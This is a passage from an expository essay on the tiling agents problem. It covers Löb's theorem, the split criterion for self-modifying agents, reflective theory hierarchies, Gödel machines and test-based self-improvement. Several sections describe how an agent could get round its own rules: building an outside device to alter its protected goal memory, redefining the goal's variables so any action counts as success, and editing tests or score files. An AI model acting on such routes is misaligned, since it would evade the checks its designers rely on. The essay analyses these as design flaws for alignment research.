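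Having two rules is not enough to avoid Löb's theorem. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) describes a toy model in which a program may be offered chocolate or a successor. One candidate program always accepts chocolate, but accepts a successor only if Peano arithmetic proves that the successor is a "winner". Although it has separate rules for the two offers, it refuses to accept itself, for reasons like those behind Gödel's theorem. Another candidate accepts only successors with exactly its own source code, so it accepts itself but would reject a copy with the slightest change in how it is written. The split criterion avoids both failures because its rewrite condition requires a proof about how the later program decides. The proof need not show that the program's decisions turn out well, and programs with very different code can pass.

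### Four actions in the register world

Suppose that a run in the register world ends as soon as the agent writes to the registers, and that the designers classify writing to the registers as an outside action and changing the program as self-modification. Four possible actions illustrate how ψ works.

When the action is writing 2 and 6, ψ amounts to e → G. The agent proves this by adding and multiplying, as the simplest agent did, so it may take the action.

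If the agent wrote 3 and 5, the sum would be right but the product would be 15 instead of 12, so the result would cost $1,000. T proves that this action would not achieve G. The weakness in the material conditional causes no problem here. As with the simplest agent, if the agent takes any outside action for which it finds a proof of ψ, a consistent T cannot prove that the agent will not write 3 and 5. So the agent leaves the registers unchanged.

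**Installing a faster search.** Suppose the old program searches for proofs in order of length, starting with the shortest. The new one solves a quadratic equation to find a promising pair of numbers, then looks for a proof about that pair. It keeps the old verifier. The agent can prove ψ of this rewrite by the four lines above, without knowing which pair the new search will propose or why the method works. It must examine the part of the program between the search and the registers. It must also show that the search cannot write to the memory that holds the verifier, since otherwise line 2 could fail once the program is running. This rewrite respects the Vingean principle because the new program's choices appear in the proof only in the phrase "for every action b".

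Now suppose that the new program has no verifier and carries out whatever its search proposes. Line 2 is false of this program, so the four-line argument fails. The agent could try to show that T proves ψ for each proposal the search will make, but to do so it would have to follow the search to its end. If the search would propose 3 and 5, then a sound T does not prove ψ for the rewrite.

The criterion permits some rewrites that remove the verifier. For example, the agent can rewrite itself into a program that writes 2 and 6 and then stops, without searching or checking. T proves that writing 2 and 6 satisfies ψ, so by necessitation T also proves that this is provable in T. Since writing 2 and 6 is the program's only action, the rewrite condition holds. The agent no longer needs a verifier because it has in effect worked out its whole future before the rewrite.

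### What the designers can prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state no guarantee for the split criterion, but one follows from the definition of ψ by mathematical induction. It needs these assumptions:

- T is sound.
- Every action is either an outside action or a self-modification, and not both.
- Outside actions leave the agent's program, including any verifier, as it was.
- A self-modification changes the program and nothing else.

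A program is compliant if T proves ψ for every action it takes. The first program is compliant because its designers gave it a verifier that allows only actions with a proof of ψ.

Suppose that the current program is compliant and takes an action a. Then T proves ψ(a), and since T is sound, ψ(a) is true. If a is an outside action, then a → G is true, and since the agent does a, G comes about. The program stays the same, so it is still compliant. If a is a self-modification, the rewrite condition is true of it. Since the agent has carried out a, T proves ψ for every action the new program takes, so the new program is compliant too.

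By induction, every program in the series is compliant, however many rewrites there are. Every outside action they take achieves the goal. If they never take one, nothing happens to the outside world and the result is ∅.

In the register world, the first outside action ends the run, so its effect on the verifier does not matter. The assumption matters for an agent that acts on the world repeatedly, such as the one that manages a dam for centuries. If opening a sluice could flood the room that holds the agent's computer, a proof that opening it lowers the water today would not ensure that a compliant program is in charge tomorrow.

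The dam agent could justify only seven moves to new computers when it relied on a ladder of theories starting at T7. With the split criterion, it can justify the moves in years 80 and 800 by the same argument as the move in year 10, provided that moving to a new computer counts as self-modification. It also loses no mathematical strength, because every program in the series uses the same T. If T can prove that the player always defeats the hydra, then the last agent can prove it too.

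The designers need a stronger theory than the agent's, because their induction uses the soundness of T. T+1, which is one level up and adds the soundness schema for T with a number variable, is enough for them to carry out the whole induction and prove that every program in an endless series is compliant. The agent keeps using T through every rewrite, whereas on the ladder each rewrite uses up a level.

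The agent's theory has to be sound, and consistency is not enough. Suppose an agent uses the consistent but unsound theory that adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, together with a correct description of the registers. The false axiom does no harm to its direct decisions about the registers. It will not write 5 in both, for the same reason that it will not write 3 and 5. But because its theory contains Peano arithmetic, the agent can prove that its own theory is inconsistent. It can also prove that an inconsistent theory proves everything, so it can prove □⌜ψ(b)⌝ for every action b, and hence the rewrite condition for any rewrite. The agent may therefore turn itself into a program that writes 5 in both registers and stops.

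### What the agent still cannot prove

The agent cannot carry out the designers' induction itself. To show that the faster search will lead to ∅ or G, it would have to infer e → G from □⌜e → G⌝ for every outside action e that the new program might take. Löb's theorem blocks this inference, as it did for the parent in the last section. The agent can now rewrite itself because ψ no longer requires a proof that the result will be good.

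Whether the agent trusts its successor then depends partly on how trust is defined. *Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes trust between agents that share axioms as the ability to prove formally that the later agents' conclusions will be true. An agent that uses the split criterion does not trust its successor in this sense. Its designers have reason to think that its rewrites serve the goal, but the agent approves them for a reason that does not refer to the goal.

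Under the split criterion, the rewrite condition ψ does not distinguish useful rewrites from useless ones. It permits the agent to install a search that is a thousand times faster, one that is a thousand times slower, or a program that never does anything. Fallenstein and Soares borrow from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, the aim of building a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". In their design, the default policy guards against destruction, and the untrusted suggester is supposed to find something beneficial. The suggester, about which nobody has proved anything, therefore chooses among the permitted rewrites.

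The agent can also justify leaving its program as it is, which the ZFC agent that Fallenstein and Soares studied could not do. Leaving the program alone can be treated as replacing it with an identical one, so the four-line argument applies directly. But an agent that can always justify waiting may put off its task forever, a problem known as the procrastination paradox.

The difference between the two conditions has a stranger consequence, which the 2013 paper does not mention. Suppose the agent has proved that T proves e → G but has not proved e → G itself, as in Weaver's example of the assistant's report. The agent may not do e, because the outside condition requires a proof of e → G and the agent has proved only □⌜e → G⌝.

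However, the agent may rewrite itself into a program that does e and then stops. The only later action is e, for which the rewrite condition requires only □⌜ψ(e)⌝. Since e is an outside action, ψ(e) is equivalent in T to e → G, so the agent can prove □⌜ψ(e)⌝ from what it already knows. The rewrite is therefore permitted, and the new program immediately does e, which the old program could not do.

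If T is sound, this is safe, and it lets the agent use its assistant's report without fetching and checking the proof. With two rewrites in a row, the agent could act on a proof that T proves that a proof exists. But it is odd for a decision about two registers to depend on whether the agent makes it before or after changing its program, since the agent knows the same things about the registers in both cases.

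### Where the criterion permits too much or too little

Three more cases show how much the results depend on the way designers sort actions and on which actions are available. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not examine these cases, but each follows from the definition of ψ under the sorting reading.

Suppose the designers count writing in the registers as an outside action and changing the program as self-modification, but forget that the agent can also send messages, which then belong to neither kind. For the action of sending a message that asks a technician to write 5 in both registers, externalOK and internalOK are both false, so both halves of ψ are true whatever the message leads to. If T can prove that this action belongs to neither kind, it proves ψ of the action in one more line, and the agent may send the message.

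An action whose kind the agent cannot determine is less dangerous than one it knows to be of neither kind. The agent has no proof that either half of ψ holds automatically, so it must usually prove both that the action achieves G and that every later action will have a proof of ψ. A designer can close the gap by defining internalOK(a) as "a is not an outside action", in which case the message would count as self-modification. Alternatively, the designer can add a third requirement to ψ, that a belongs to at least one of the two kinds, and the message would then fail the test. The first fix would be little improvement, since the rewrite condition does not cover what the message itself does to the registers.

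**A rewrite with nothing else to do.** Suppose that technicians have disconnected the agent from the registers, and the only action left to it, now and later, is a rewrite r that reinstalls its program. The phrase "for every later action b" then covers only r, and ψ(r) is equivalent to

r → □⌜ψ(r)⌝.

The agent can prove this without looking at the program that r installs:

1. □⌜ψ(r)⌝ → (r → □⌜ψ(r)⌝). Any statement implies itself, with or without a further condition.
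2. □⌜ψ(r)⌝ → ψ(r). By the equivalence above, the part of line 1 in brackets is ψ(r).
3. ψ(r). By Löb's theorem, from line 2.

Here Löb's theorem allows r instead of blocking it. The sentence ψ(r) is close to Henkin's sentence and is provable for the same reason, so the agent may carry out r repeatedly, without end.

The same argument works if there are several rewrites and each leads only to others in the group. Let C be the statement that ψ holds of all of them. If C is provable, then ψ is provable of each rewrite, so every rewrite condition in the group is true, and therefore C is true. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves C. An agent could therefore switch between two programs forever, with a proof for every switch.

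This endless rewriting is useless, but it does not contradict the designers' guarantee, because the agent never takes an outside action. Once the technicians reconnect the registers, the rewrite condition also covers writing 3 and 5. The agent must then prove that it will write these numbers only if T proves that they achieve G. The three lines above don't help prove this, so the agent has to examine the verifier again. The split criterion does not approve everything, because for outside actions ψ ends in a plain statement about the goal with no further □. A single criterion that refers to its own provability for every action never reaches such a statement, and one attempt of this kind does permit anything. Even so, the split criterion never requires the agent to stop rewriting and write 2 and 6.

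Suppose the agent can build a second machine and install an exact copy of its program on it, including the verifier. If the designers classify this as an outside action, ψ(s) reduces to s → G. To prove this implication, the agent would have to show that whatever the copy proves is true, which brings back the soundness schema and with it the Löbian obstacle. The agent would also have to show that the copy will find an action to take, because the outside condition does not accept ∅ as a result. Replacing G with ∅ ∨ G would solve only this second problem.

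If the designers classify the same action as self-modification and let b range over the copy's actions, the agent approves it immediately by the four-line argument. The two cases involve the same program, theory and hardware, and differ only in how the designers classify the action.

Soares gives an example in which there is little basis for distinguishing self-modification from other actions. Botworld is a simulated grid on which robots move, each controlled by a program on its processor. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that it will succeed in setting the program its own processor runs at the next time step. It can prove the same about the processor of a new robot it can build. In the causal graph, the robot's own next version and the new robot are both places where a program can go. The split criterion would let the robot install its present program in its own processor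 but not in the new robot's, unless the designers had decided that building a robot counts as self-modification.

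## Does an agent need one rule for all its actions?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think a designer should avoid the split criterion if there is an alternative. They would prefer a naturalistic criterion, a single test for all actions that follows the naturalistic principle. The Botworld robot shows part of the reason, since its designers had to decide whether building a second robot counts as self-modification. Designers can settle such questions in advance for a small simulated world, but this is harder when an agent can buy parts, build machines and change how it represents its goal.

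### A processor that arrives in a box

Suppose the agent that looks after the dam orders a second processor. While the processor is in the supplier's warehouse, it is part of the outside world. A month later it runs half of the agent's proof search and is part of the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that it must have changed from outside to inside at some moment. That moment might be when the box arrives, when a technician connects the processor, when the agent copies code onto it or when the agent first uses one of its results. The agent cannot apply the split criterion ψ without specifying which moment it is.

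Ordering the processor already causes a problem for the split criterion. If the order counts as an outside action, the agent must prove that placing it brings about the goal. The order helps lower the water only because of what the agent will later prove and do with the extra computing power, so the agent would have to show that its own later proofs lead to good results. That requires the soundness schema, which the split criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

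If the designers instead count the order as self-modification, the agent has to prove only that it will afterwards take no action without a proof of ψ. This is much easier to prove, but it would be just as easy if the processor cost the dam's whole maintenance budget. The rewrite condition does not mention the goal, so it places no limit on what the agent spends.

The designers could reply that they need only a workable definition, even if there is no natural one. They might count hardware as part of the agent once the agent first copies code onto it. But suppose the new processor arrives with a program that can write to the old processor's memory. The agent's program is then at risk as soon as a technician connects the two, before the agent has copied anything. To write a good definition, the designers must anticipate such connections before they know what hardware the agent will use.

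Fallenstein and Soares raise a more extreme case, in which a self-improving system eventually spreads over many computers and no single computer is the agent. A list of the agent's original parts would then be little help in deciding which actions are self-modifications.

### Getting around the inner rule

Designers may want a stricter rule for self-modification than for other actions. For example, they could forbid the agent to change the memory that stores its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that the agent could still build an outside device that makes the forbidden change. The agent may do this without any wish to escape, because building the device passes its test for actions and changing the memory directly does not.

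How serious this is depends on the outer rule. Under ψ, the agent may build the device only if it proves that doing so achieves the goal. Suppose the goal is for the reservoir to be below a certain mark at midnight, and the device would open the sluice at 10 p.m. and write a new program into the agent's memory at 1 a.m. If T proves that the water will be low enough at midnight, building the device meets the outside condition, whatever the new program does the next day. The designers' guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that outside actions leave the agent's program unchanged.

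The agent can also get around the outer rule by modifying itself. In the last section, an agent that could not take an outside action directly was allowed to rewrite itself into a program that took it. When both routes lead to the same result, only the weaker rule limits the agent.

The designers could try to repair this by letting an action belong to both kinds, so that ψ requires both of its halves. The machine that opens the sluice would then also count as self-modification, and the agent would have to prove that the new program acts only on proofs of ψ. This blocks the bad rewrite. But even if the agent simply opens the sluice itself, an engineer who inspects the dam afterwards might update the agent's software. The agent would have to prove either that opening the sluice will not lead to such an update or that the updated program will meet the condition. The repair causes no problems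 in the register world, where there are no engineers, but at the dam it could prevent the agent from doing anything.

### Successors with extra requirements

Another problem tempts designers to make a special rule for successors. A parent with goal G might build a successor that acts only after proving that its action achieves both G and some further requirement B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the addition a barnacle. The parent's criterion does not exclude it, because

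b → (∅ ∨ (G ∧ B)) implies b → (∅ ∨ G).

Anything that achieves both G and B achieves G, so a parent that could trust its successor's proofs would have no reason to reject this successor.

In the register world, let B be the requirement that the smaller number go in the first register. The successor can still write 2 and 6 but not 6 and 2, which does no harm yet. But its goal is now G ∧ B, and by the same reasoning it can approve a third agent with another requirement C, that the larger number go in the first register. No pair with sum 8 and product 12 satisfies both B and C, so the third agent never acts. The result is worth $0 instead of a possible $20, although each agent passed its parent's test.

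The split criterion also permits barnacles. Suppose a rewrite installs a program that uses the same criterion with G ∧ B in place of G. Let D be the statement that any action that satisfies the new criterion satisfies ψ. For outside actions, this is the simple implication above. For rewrites, the agent can argue as follows:

1. Suppose T proves D.
2. Then whenever T proves that a later action satisfies the new criterion, T also proves ψ for it.
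3. So any rewrite that satisfies the new criterion satisfies ψ, and D is true.
4. T can carry out this argument, so it proves □⌜D⌝ → D. By Löb's theorem, T proves D.

The new program takes an action only if it has a proof that the action satisfies the new criterion. By D, there is also a proof of ψ for each such action, so the agent may install the program.

To keep barnacles out, designers would need a rule that the successor's goal must be exactly G. The simplest version freezes the line of code that states the goal, such as "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". But other code determines what that line means, so a rewrite could leave it alone and redefine x as always 2 and y as always 6, whatever the registers hold. The agent would then consider its goal achieved after any action, including writing 5 in both registers. Amin's demonstration, in which a program changed its own interpreter, also relies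 on the fact that an expression's value can change while its text stays the same.

The designers would therefore have to freeze the definitions of x and y as well, along with the description of the registers and the rules for applying it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conclude that freezing the goal's representation requires freezing everything that interprets it. This limits how much the agent can improve, and it may not even preserve the goal. Suppose the dam agent must keep the water below 40 feet, and engineers replace its gauge with one that measures in metres. A reading of 15 now means about 49 feet, but the frozen code still treats it as 15 feet, so the agent has to change the code to keep the same goal.

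A better rule would let the agent change the representation if it proves that the new goal is satisfied in exactly the same situations as the old one. Barnacles may also matter less to an agent that compares the expected utility of successors. A successor that insists on B will often achieve less of what the parent values, or give up more to achieve it, and then the parent has a reason to prefer one without B. The problem arises largely because the criterion only passes or fails successors and cannot rank those that pass.

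### Treating the agent as part of its environment

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of an intelligent agent, acts on its environment from outside. As Fallenstein and Soares explain, it assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's framework of *space-time embedded intelligence*, a future version of the agent is part of the environment, so the agent has to convince itself that this version will behave well.

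In the simplified version that Fallenstein and Soares study, the agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. The action includes both what the agent does in the outside world, such as moving a robot arm, and the state in which it leaves its own program. Since every action has both parts, nobody has to separate external actions from self-modifications.

Suppose that after action a, the agent will respond to its next observation o′ according to a policy π′. The expected utility of a is then

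EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum runs over all possible next observations. P′(o′) is the probability of observing o′, and EU′(o′, π′(o′)) is the expected utility of responding to it as the policy prescribes. The symbol ∗ stands for a breakdown of the boundary between the agent and its environment, after which observations and policy no longer describe how the agent behaves. P′(∗) is the probability of such a breakdown, and EU′∗ is the expected utility if it happens.

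For example, suppose the dam agent can open a sluice fully or halfway. Opening it fully has an expected utility of 0.9 if the computer keeps working, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the water floods the computer room, in which case the expected utility is 0.1. The total is

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.884.

Opening the sluice halfway is the better action if it carries no risk of flooding and has an expected utility of 0.89. But an agent that assumed it would survive would compare 0.89 with 0.9 and open the sluice fully.

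This framework also lets an agent compare a complete redesign, a small change and no change in the same terms. But an agent that uses it faces the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle doesn't arise for AIXI, which assumes that its successors act well, or for an agent using the split criterion, which doesn't check whether they do.

### The case for separate rules

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede that a more permissive inner rule might suit programs that never alter their hardware. If a program runs on one sealed computer and can rewrite only its own memory, its designers can list every memory location that belongs to it, and the list never changes. The program cannot buy a processor or build a device to open its case. The arguments about moving boundaries and outside devices barely apply to such a program, although the designers still have to ensure that the goal keeps its meaning.

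A defender of separate rules could also extend the inner rule to successors that run on other hardware. A parent would check only that its successor takes no action without a proof in T that the action is safe, and that any successor it builds has the same two restrictions. The parent would not have to prove that the successor's conclusions are true. If the designers are right to trust T, they can trust the whole series for much the same reason they can trust the series of programs under ψ. The Botworld robot could then install its program in a new robot as easily as in its own processor.

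This proposal replaces the boundary between inside and outside with one between building a reasoner and doing anything else. Its drawback is that every successor must keep the same logic. If T contained only the axioms of set theory, this might matter little, since those axioms are enough for most ordinary mathematics. But T also describes the agent's world, and the dam agent's description will need to change when engineers install a new gauge. The designers would have to separate the axioms that stay fixed from the information the agent can update, and decide what evidence justifies an update.

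The proposal also leaves some agents unclassified. The dam agent might want to hire a technician, who reasons about the work but does not prove theorems in T. If hiring counts as building a reasoner, the rule forbids it, but if it counts as an ordinary action, the agent must prove that the technician will do the job well.

Another reason for separate rules is that mistakes in self-modification can last longer. Writing a wrong pair in the registers costs $1,000 once, but a rewrite that makes the agent do so in each of its next hundred runs costs $100,000. It seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence for the rewrite.

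But some outside actions also have lasting effects, such as breaching the dam, while some rewrites hardly matter, such as changing the colour of a status display. A single rule that weighs consequences already requires more care when more is at stake. Designers may still want an additional rule for rewrites because the agent could misjudge the consequences, and a bad rewrite could damage its ability to notice the mistake. This is a good reason for caution, but the designers would still have to decide what counts as part of the agent.

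### Letting a successor think but not act

Designers could also limit what successors can do. A second agent might be allowed to reason but not to act, like the assistant that Weaver describes. The machine that built the assistant does not have to prove that the assistant will act well, because the assistant only reports theorems.

The machine still has to check each proof it receives. Weaver suggests allowing it to act on a proof that a statement is provable just as it would on a proof of the statement itself. This changes the machine's rule for acting on the world, so the restriction on the assistant is not enough to solve the problem.

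The restriction also leaves the assistant some influence. If the machine may act on any of several valid proofs and uses the first one it receives, the assistant determines which action the machine takes. This is harmless in the register world, where the assistant only determines whether the machine writes 2 and 6 or 6 and 2. It matters more if the assistant can choose between two ways of lowering the water, one of which floods a field that the designers forgot to mention in the goal.

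The restriction works for a parent that stays in charge, but not for the dam agent. Its old computer will eventually wear out, and a program on a new computer will then have to open the sluice.

### A level that the agent cannot rewrite

A less restrictive design lets the successor act but keeps some of its code from being rewritten. For instance, the designers could store the verifier in read-only memory and let the agent change everything else. A search program of any design could then propose actions, but the original verifier would have to approve each one before it took place. The agent would not have to prove with each rewrite that its verifier is intact, as long as it could not bypass or replace the read-only memory.

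A similar proposal for learning systems assumes a fixed meta level. The designers choose a learning algorithm that the system cannot change, though what it learns can still become very powerful. Some desirable properties might be easier to prove, or at least to argue for, if the algorithm stays the same. Designers who want a system for a limited purpose may therefore not need a theory of agents that rewrite themselves completely.

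One objection is that a fixed learning algorithm does not determine what the system learns. If the designers do not understand the learned part, they cannot rule out that it contains a planner whose aims include changing the system. A proof that learning eventually leads to good behavior may not help, because a system complicated enough to be interesting may take too long to get there, and the designers need to know how it behaves in the meantime.

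A defender can reply that a good enough guarantee would also show that any such planner is too limited to start improving itself. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee much harder to obtain. The guarantee would have to cover everything the learned part might do to the fixed level, including through people or machines outside the system. The verifier in read-only memory raises a simpler version of the same problem, because the designers must show that no action by the agent will lead someone to replace the chip.

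### Gödel machines

As Fallenstein and Soares describe it, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved a target theorem, which states that rewriting is better than not rewriting. The target theorem and the rewrite condition in ψ both test changes to the agent's own code, but the target theorem is about how well things will turn out, whereas the rewrite condition is only about how the new program will choose its actions. The Gödel machine therefore has a special rule for self-modification but still runs into the Löbian obstacle.

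Fallenstein and Soares show this by translating the Gödel machine into their own framework. The machine becomes a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to rewrite itself into another suggester-verifier agent with the same kind of fallback, and so on. Schmidhuber's original design avoids the large, separate time steps of their model, so their argument applies to a close relative of it.

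This machine cannot approve a new machine that checks proofs in the same theory, for the same reason as the parent in the register world. It could accept new machines that check proofs in weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this return to the ladder of theories undesirable.

To prove that a rewrite is strictly better, the machine must also prove that keeping its present program would lead to a worse result. But it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, so the unchanged machine might later accept any policy its suggester proposed, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping its program.

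In the register world, a rewrite into a program that writes 2 and 6 is certain to earn $20. Even if the old program would never find a pair and would earn nothing, the machine must reject the rewrite unless it can prove that the old program will earn less than $20. Changing the requirement from "better" to "at least as good" would help here, because no result is worth more than $20, but it would not help with a rewrite that is certain to earn $15 in a world where $20 is possible.

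The split criterion avoids both difficulties because it requires no comparison. The agent does not have to prove how well the new program will do or how well the old one would have done.

### Testing in place of proof

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof requirement with tests. It changes its own code and evaluates the changes by the resulting program's performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A program can therefore improve itself without first proving that the change is good. The Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successor, but it does not prevent the agent from building one and measuring its performance.

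Tests give weaker assurance. If a change introduces a fault that ruins one run in a thousand, a test of 100 independent runs will miss it about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). To be 95 per cent confident that the fault ruins fewer than one run in a million, a tester would need about three million independent runs without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the test, so the dam agent could do well on ordinary days and still mishandle its first great flood.

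A proof covers every situation that the axioms describe, but it can mislead if the axioms describe the dam wrongly. For many tasks, a good test is more useful than a proof about a poor model. Fallenstein and Soares share Yudkowsky's view that formal logic suits code better than the physical world. They think self-improving systems will likely use formal logic to become very confident of some properties of their future code. The success of testing does not rule this out, because a benchmark score and a proof about code provide different information.

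Testing also requires a boundary. A program that can change the tests or the file that records its scores can get a high score without improving, so the tester must keep both where the program cannot reach them. The tests and scores then form a fixed level, as a proof checker does in a system that relies on proofs.

### Can designers rely on the boundary?

The choice between one rule and two depends mainly on whether designers can assume a stable boundary between the agent and the world. They often can for a program with a short task on a sealed computer. The split criterion then gives them a provable guarantee, while a single criterion leaves them with the Löbian obstacle. In this case, preferring a single rule is a weak reason to give up the guarantee.

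The assumption becomes less safe over time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a flood, a repair or a new connection breaks the boundary, independently of earlier years. The chance that the boundary survives a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that it survives three centuries is about 5 per cent. The annual risk could also grow as the agent improves, because a better suggester considers more actions and is more likely to find one that the designers classified wrongly.

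Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's arguments are therefore strongest for the agents that interest them most, which improve themselves many times and act widely in the world. The arguments do not prove that every such agent needs a single criterion. Designers might find a boundary they can maintain, or an inner rule that still works when the boundary moves. But a designer who relies on two rules must also protect the boundary between them.

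An agent with a single criterion can have a reason to protect the computer it runs on. Suppose the dam agent has to move to a new computer in one of two rooms, and the lower room is below the flood line. Under ψ, if the move counts as self-modification, the agent may choose either room as long as it can prove that its later actions will have the required proofs. If it can prove this for both rooms, the criterion gives it no reason to prefer the higher one. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, the higher room has a smaller P′(∗), which counts in its favour.

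## Can one rule work if the agent reasons in a different theory?

A designer can use one criterion for every action, including building a successor, by always requiring a proof of b → (∅ ∨ G) and changing the theory in which the agent looks for that proof. The finite ladder of theories takes this approach, but its agents run out of levels, so logicians and MIRI researchers have looked for theories that avoid this limit.

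### A ladder with no bottom

Suppose the levels of the ladder count up instead of down. Let N₀, N₁, N₂ and so on be theories in which each Nₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the soundness schema for the next theory:

□ₙ₊₁⌜φ⌝ → φ, for every statement φ.

Here □ₙ₊₁ means "provable in Nₙ₊₁". We say that N₀ trusts N₁ if N₀ proves the soundness schema for N₁. If it does, an agent that reasons in N₀ could approve a successor that reasons in N₁, by the same argument as on the finite ladder. That successor could approve one that reasons in N₂, and so on, and there would be no last level.

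Unlike the finite ladder, this definition looks circular, because the axioms of N₀ mention N₁, whose axioms mention N₂, and so on without end. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this form, so the definition makes sense. However, every theory it defines is inconsistent.

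N₀ is inconsistent because the theories are too much alike. If we take a proof in N₀ and raise the index of every theory in it by one, an axiom by which N₀ trusts N₁ becomes an axiom by which N₁ trusts N₂, so the result should be a proof in N₁. The statement 0 = 1 mentions no theory and doesn't change, so if N₀ proved 0 = 1, N₁ would too. N₀ can prove this implication, and because it trusts N₁, it also proves that N₁ is consistent. It therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do.

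This is only a sketch, because statements about N₁ are statements about numbers, and a proof could use some fact about the number 1 that fails for 2. A slightly different argument avoids the difficulty. Let Q be the statement "some theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Each Nₙ proves that Nₙ₊₁ is consistent, so each Nₙ proves Q. Peano arithmetic can prove this about all the theories at once, because they share one definition.
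2. Add Q to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting theory proves that some Nₘ is consistent.
3. That Nₘ contains Peano arithmetic and proves Q. Since Nₘ is consistent, Peano arithmetic with Q added is consistent too.
4. So Peano arithmetic with Q added proves its own consistency, which means that it is inconsistent.
5. Every Nₙ contains Peano arithmetic and proves Q, so every Nₙ is inconsistent.

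Using truth instead of provability produces the same inconsistent sequence of theories. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a forum post, considers a language with infinitely many numbered truth predicates, each of which works only for sentences whose own truth predicates have higher numbers. Such a predicate lets a theory prove that the next theory's axioms and rules are sound, which leads to the inconsistency.

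### Trust on a condition

Marcello Herreshoff repaired the sequence by attaching a condition to each theory's trust in the next. The condition involves ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Call a number clean if it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The theory Hₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the axioms

n is clean → (□ₙ₊₁⌜φ⌝ → φ), for every statement φ,

where □ₙ₊₁ now means "provable in Hₙ₊₁". Checking whether a particular number is clean is a finite calculation, so if 7 is clean, H₇ proves it. H₇ can then drop the condition and trust H₈. If ZF is consistent, every number is clean, and every theory in the sequence trusts the next. For an agent's purposes this looks like the first sequence again.

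These theories are consistent if ZF is. To prove this, we reason in ZF and temporarily assume that ZF is inconsistent. Some number then encodes a ZF proof of a contradiction. If the smallest such number were 3 (the real one would be enormous), the condition in H₃'s extra axioms would be false, so they would add nothing and H₃ would prove the same theorems as Peano arithmetic. H₂ would be Peano arithmetic with the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic, H₁ would be one level above H₂, and H₀ one level above H₁. H₀ would therefore be a rung on the finite ladder, and ZF proves that every rung is consistent.

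ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent", and hence the contrapositive, "if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose H₀ were inconsistent. The derivation of a contradiction could be checked in ZF, so ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is consistent, and so are the later theories, because H₀ proves everything they prove.

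The condition blocks line 1 of the argument against the first sequence. Peano arithmetic can prove that any particular number, such as 7, is clean. But to show that *every* Hₙ trusts the next, it would have to prove that every number is clean. This would amount to proving that ZF is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do.

The same argument shows what is wrong with the repair. Let Z be the statement that every number is clean, and add Z to each theory in the sequence.

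1. With Z added, Hₙ trusts Hₙ₊₁. In particular, if Hₙ₊₁ refuted Z, then Z would be false.
2. Since Hₙ with Z added also has Z as an axiom, it proves that Hₙ₊₁ does not refute Z. In other words, it proves that Hₙ₊₁ with Z added is consistent.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove this for every n at once, because Z covers all numbers.
4. So the theories with Z added satisfy everything that the argument against the first sequence needed, and they are inconsistent.
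5. If adding Z to H₀ leads to a contradiction, H₀ proves that Z is false.

H₀ therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent, and so does every other theory in the sequence. Almost all mathematicians believe that this is false.

A false theorem about set theory can lead an agent to fail at its goal. Suppose the dam agent's goal is that somebody eventually opens the sluice. It considers running a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and opens the sluice when it finds one. H₀ proves that the search will succeed, so the criterion permits the agent to start the program and rely on it entirely. Because that theorem is false, the program never finds a contradiction and the sluice stays shut forever.

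*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a construction by the logician Albert Visser that uses the same device as this repair. Each of Visser's theories proves the soundness schema for the next as long as no small enough number encodes a contradiction in ZF. The theories are consistent, but they prove false statements of the form "there is a number such that...".

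Of the four requirements, Herreshoff's sequence meets the one for indefinitely tiling trust. It also meets much of the other three, as long as the reasoning the agent wants to rely on takes place in a later theory. An agent at H₅ can act on the report of an assistant that reasons in H₆. It can prove that the player defeats every hydra, since it trusts a theory that contains Peano arithmetic, and its successors can prove this too. The agent still doesn't trust H₅ itself in this way. But an agent has no good reason to trust its successors if that trust depends on a theory with false theorems.

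### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein found a way for every agent in the series to keep the same theory. The 2013 paper calls it parametric polymorphism, after a term from programming for code that works in the same way on many types of data. The theory T_κ has the usual language of arithmetic and one extra symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number. No axiom gives its value. The axioms are those of Peano arithmetic and, for every statement φ,

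κ > 0 → (□_κ⌜φ⌝ → φ[κ−1]).

□_κ means "provable in T_κ", and φ[κ−1] is the statement φ with κ−1 in place of κ. In words, if κ is more than 0, then whatever T_κ proves is true with κ reduced by one. This is weaker than the soundness schema because a theorem of T_κ can be about κ.

All the theorems of T_κ are true, whatever whole number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on the value of κ.

If κ is 0, the axioms of trust hold automatically, because κ > 0 is false. The other axioms are those of arithmetic, so every axiom is true, and so is every theorem.

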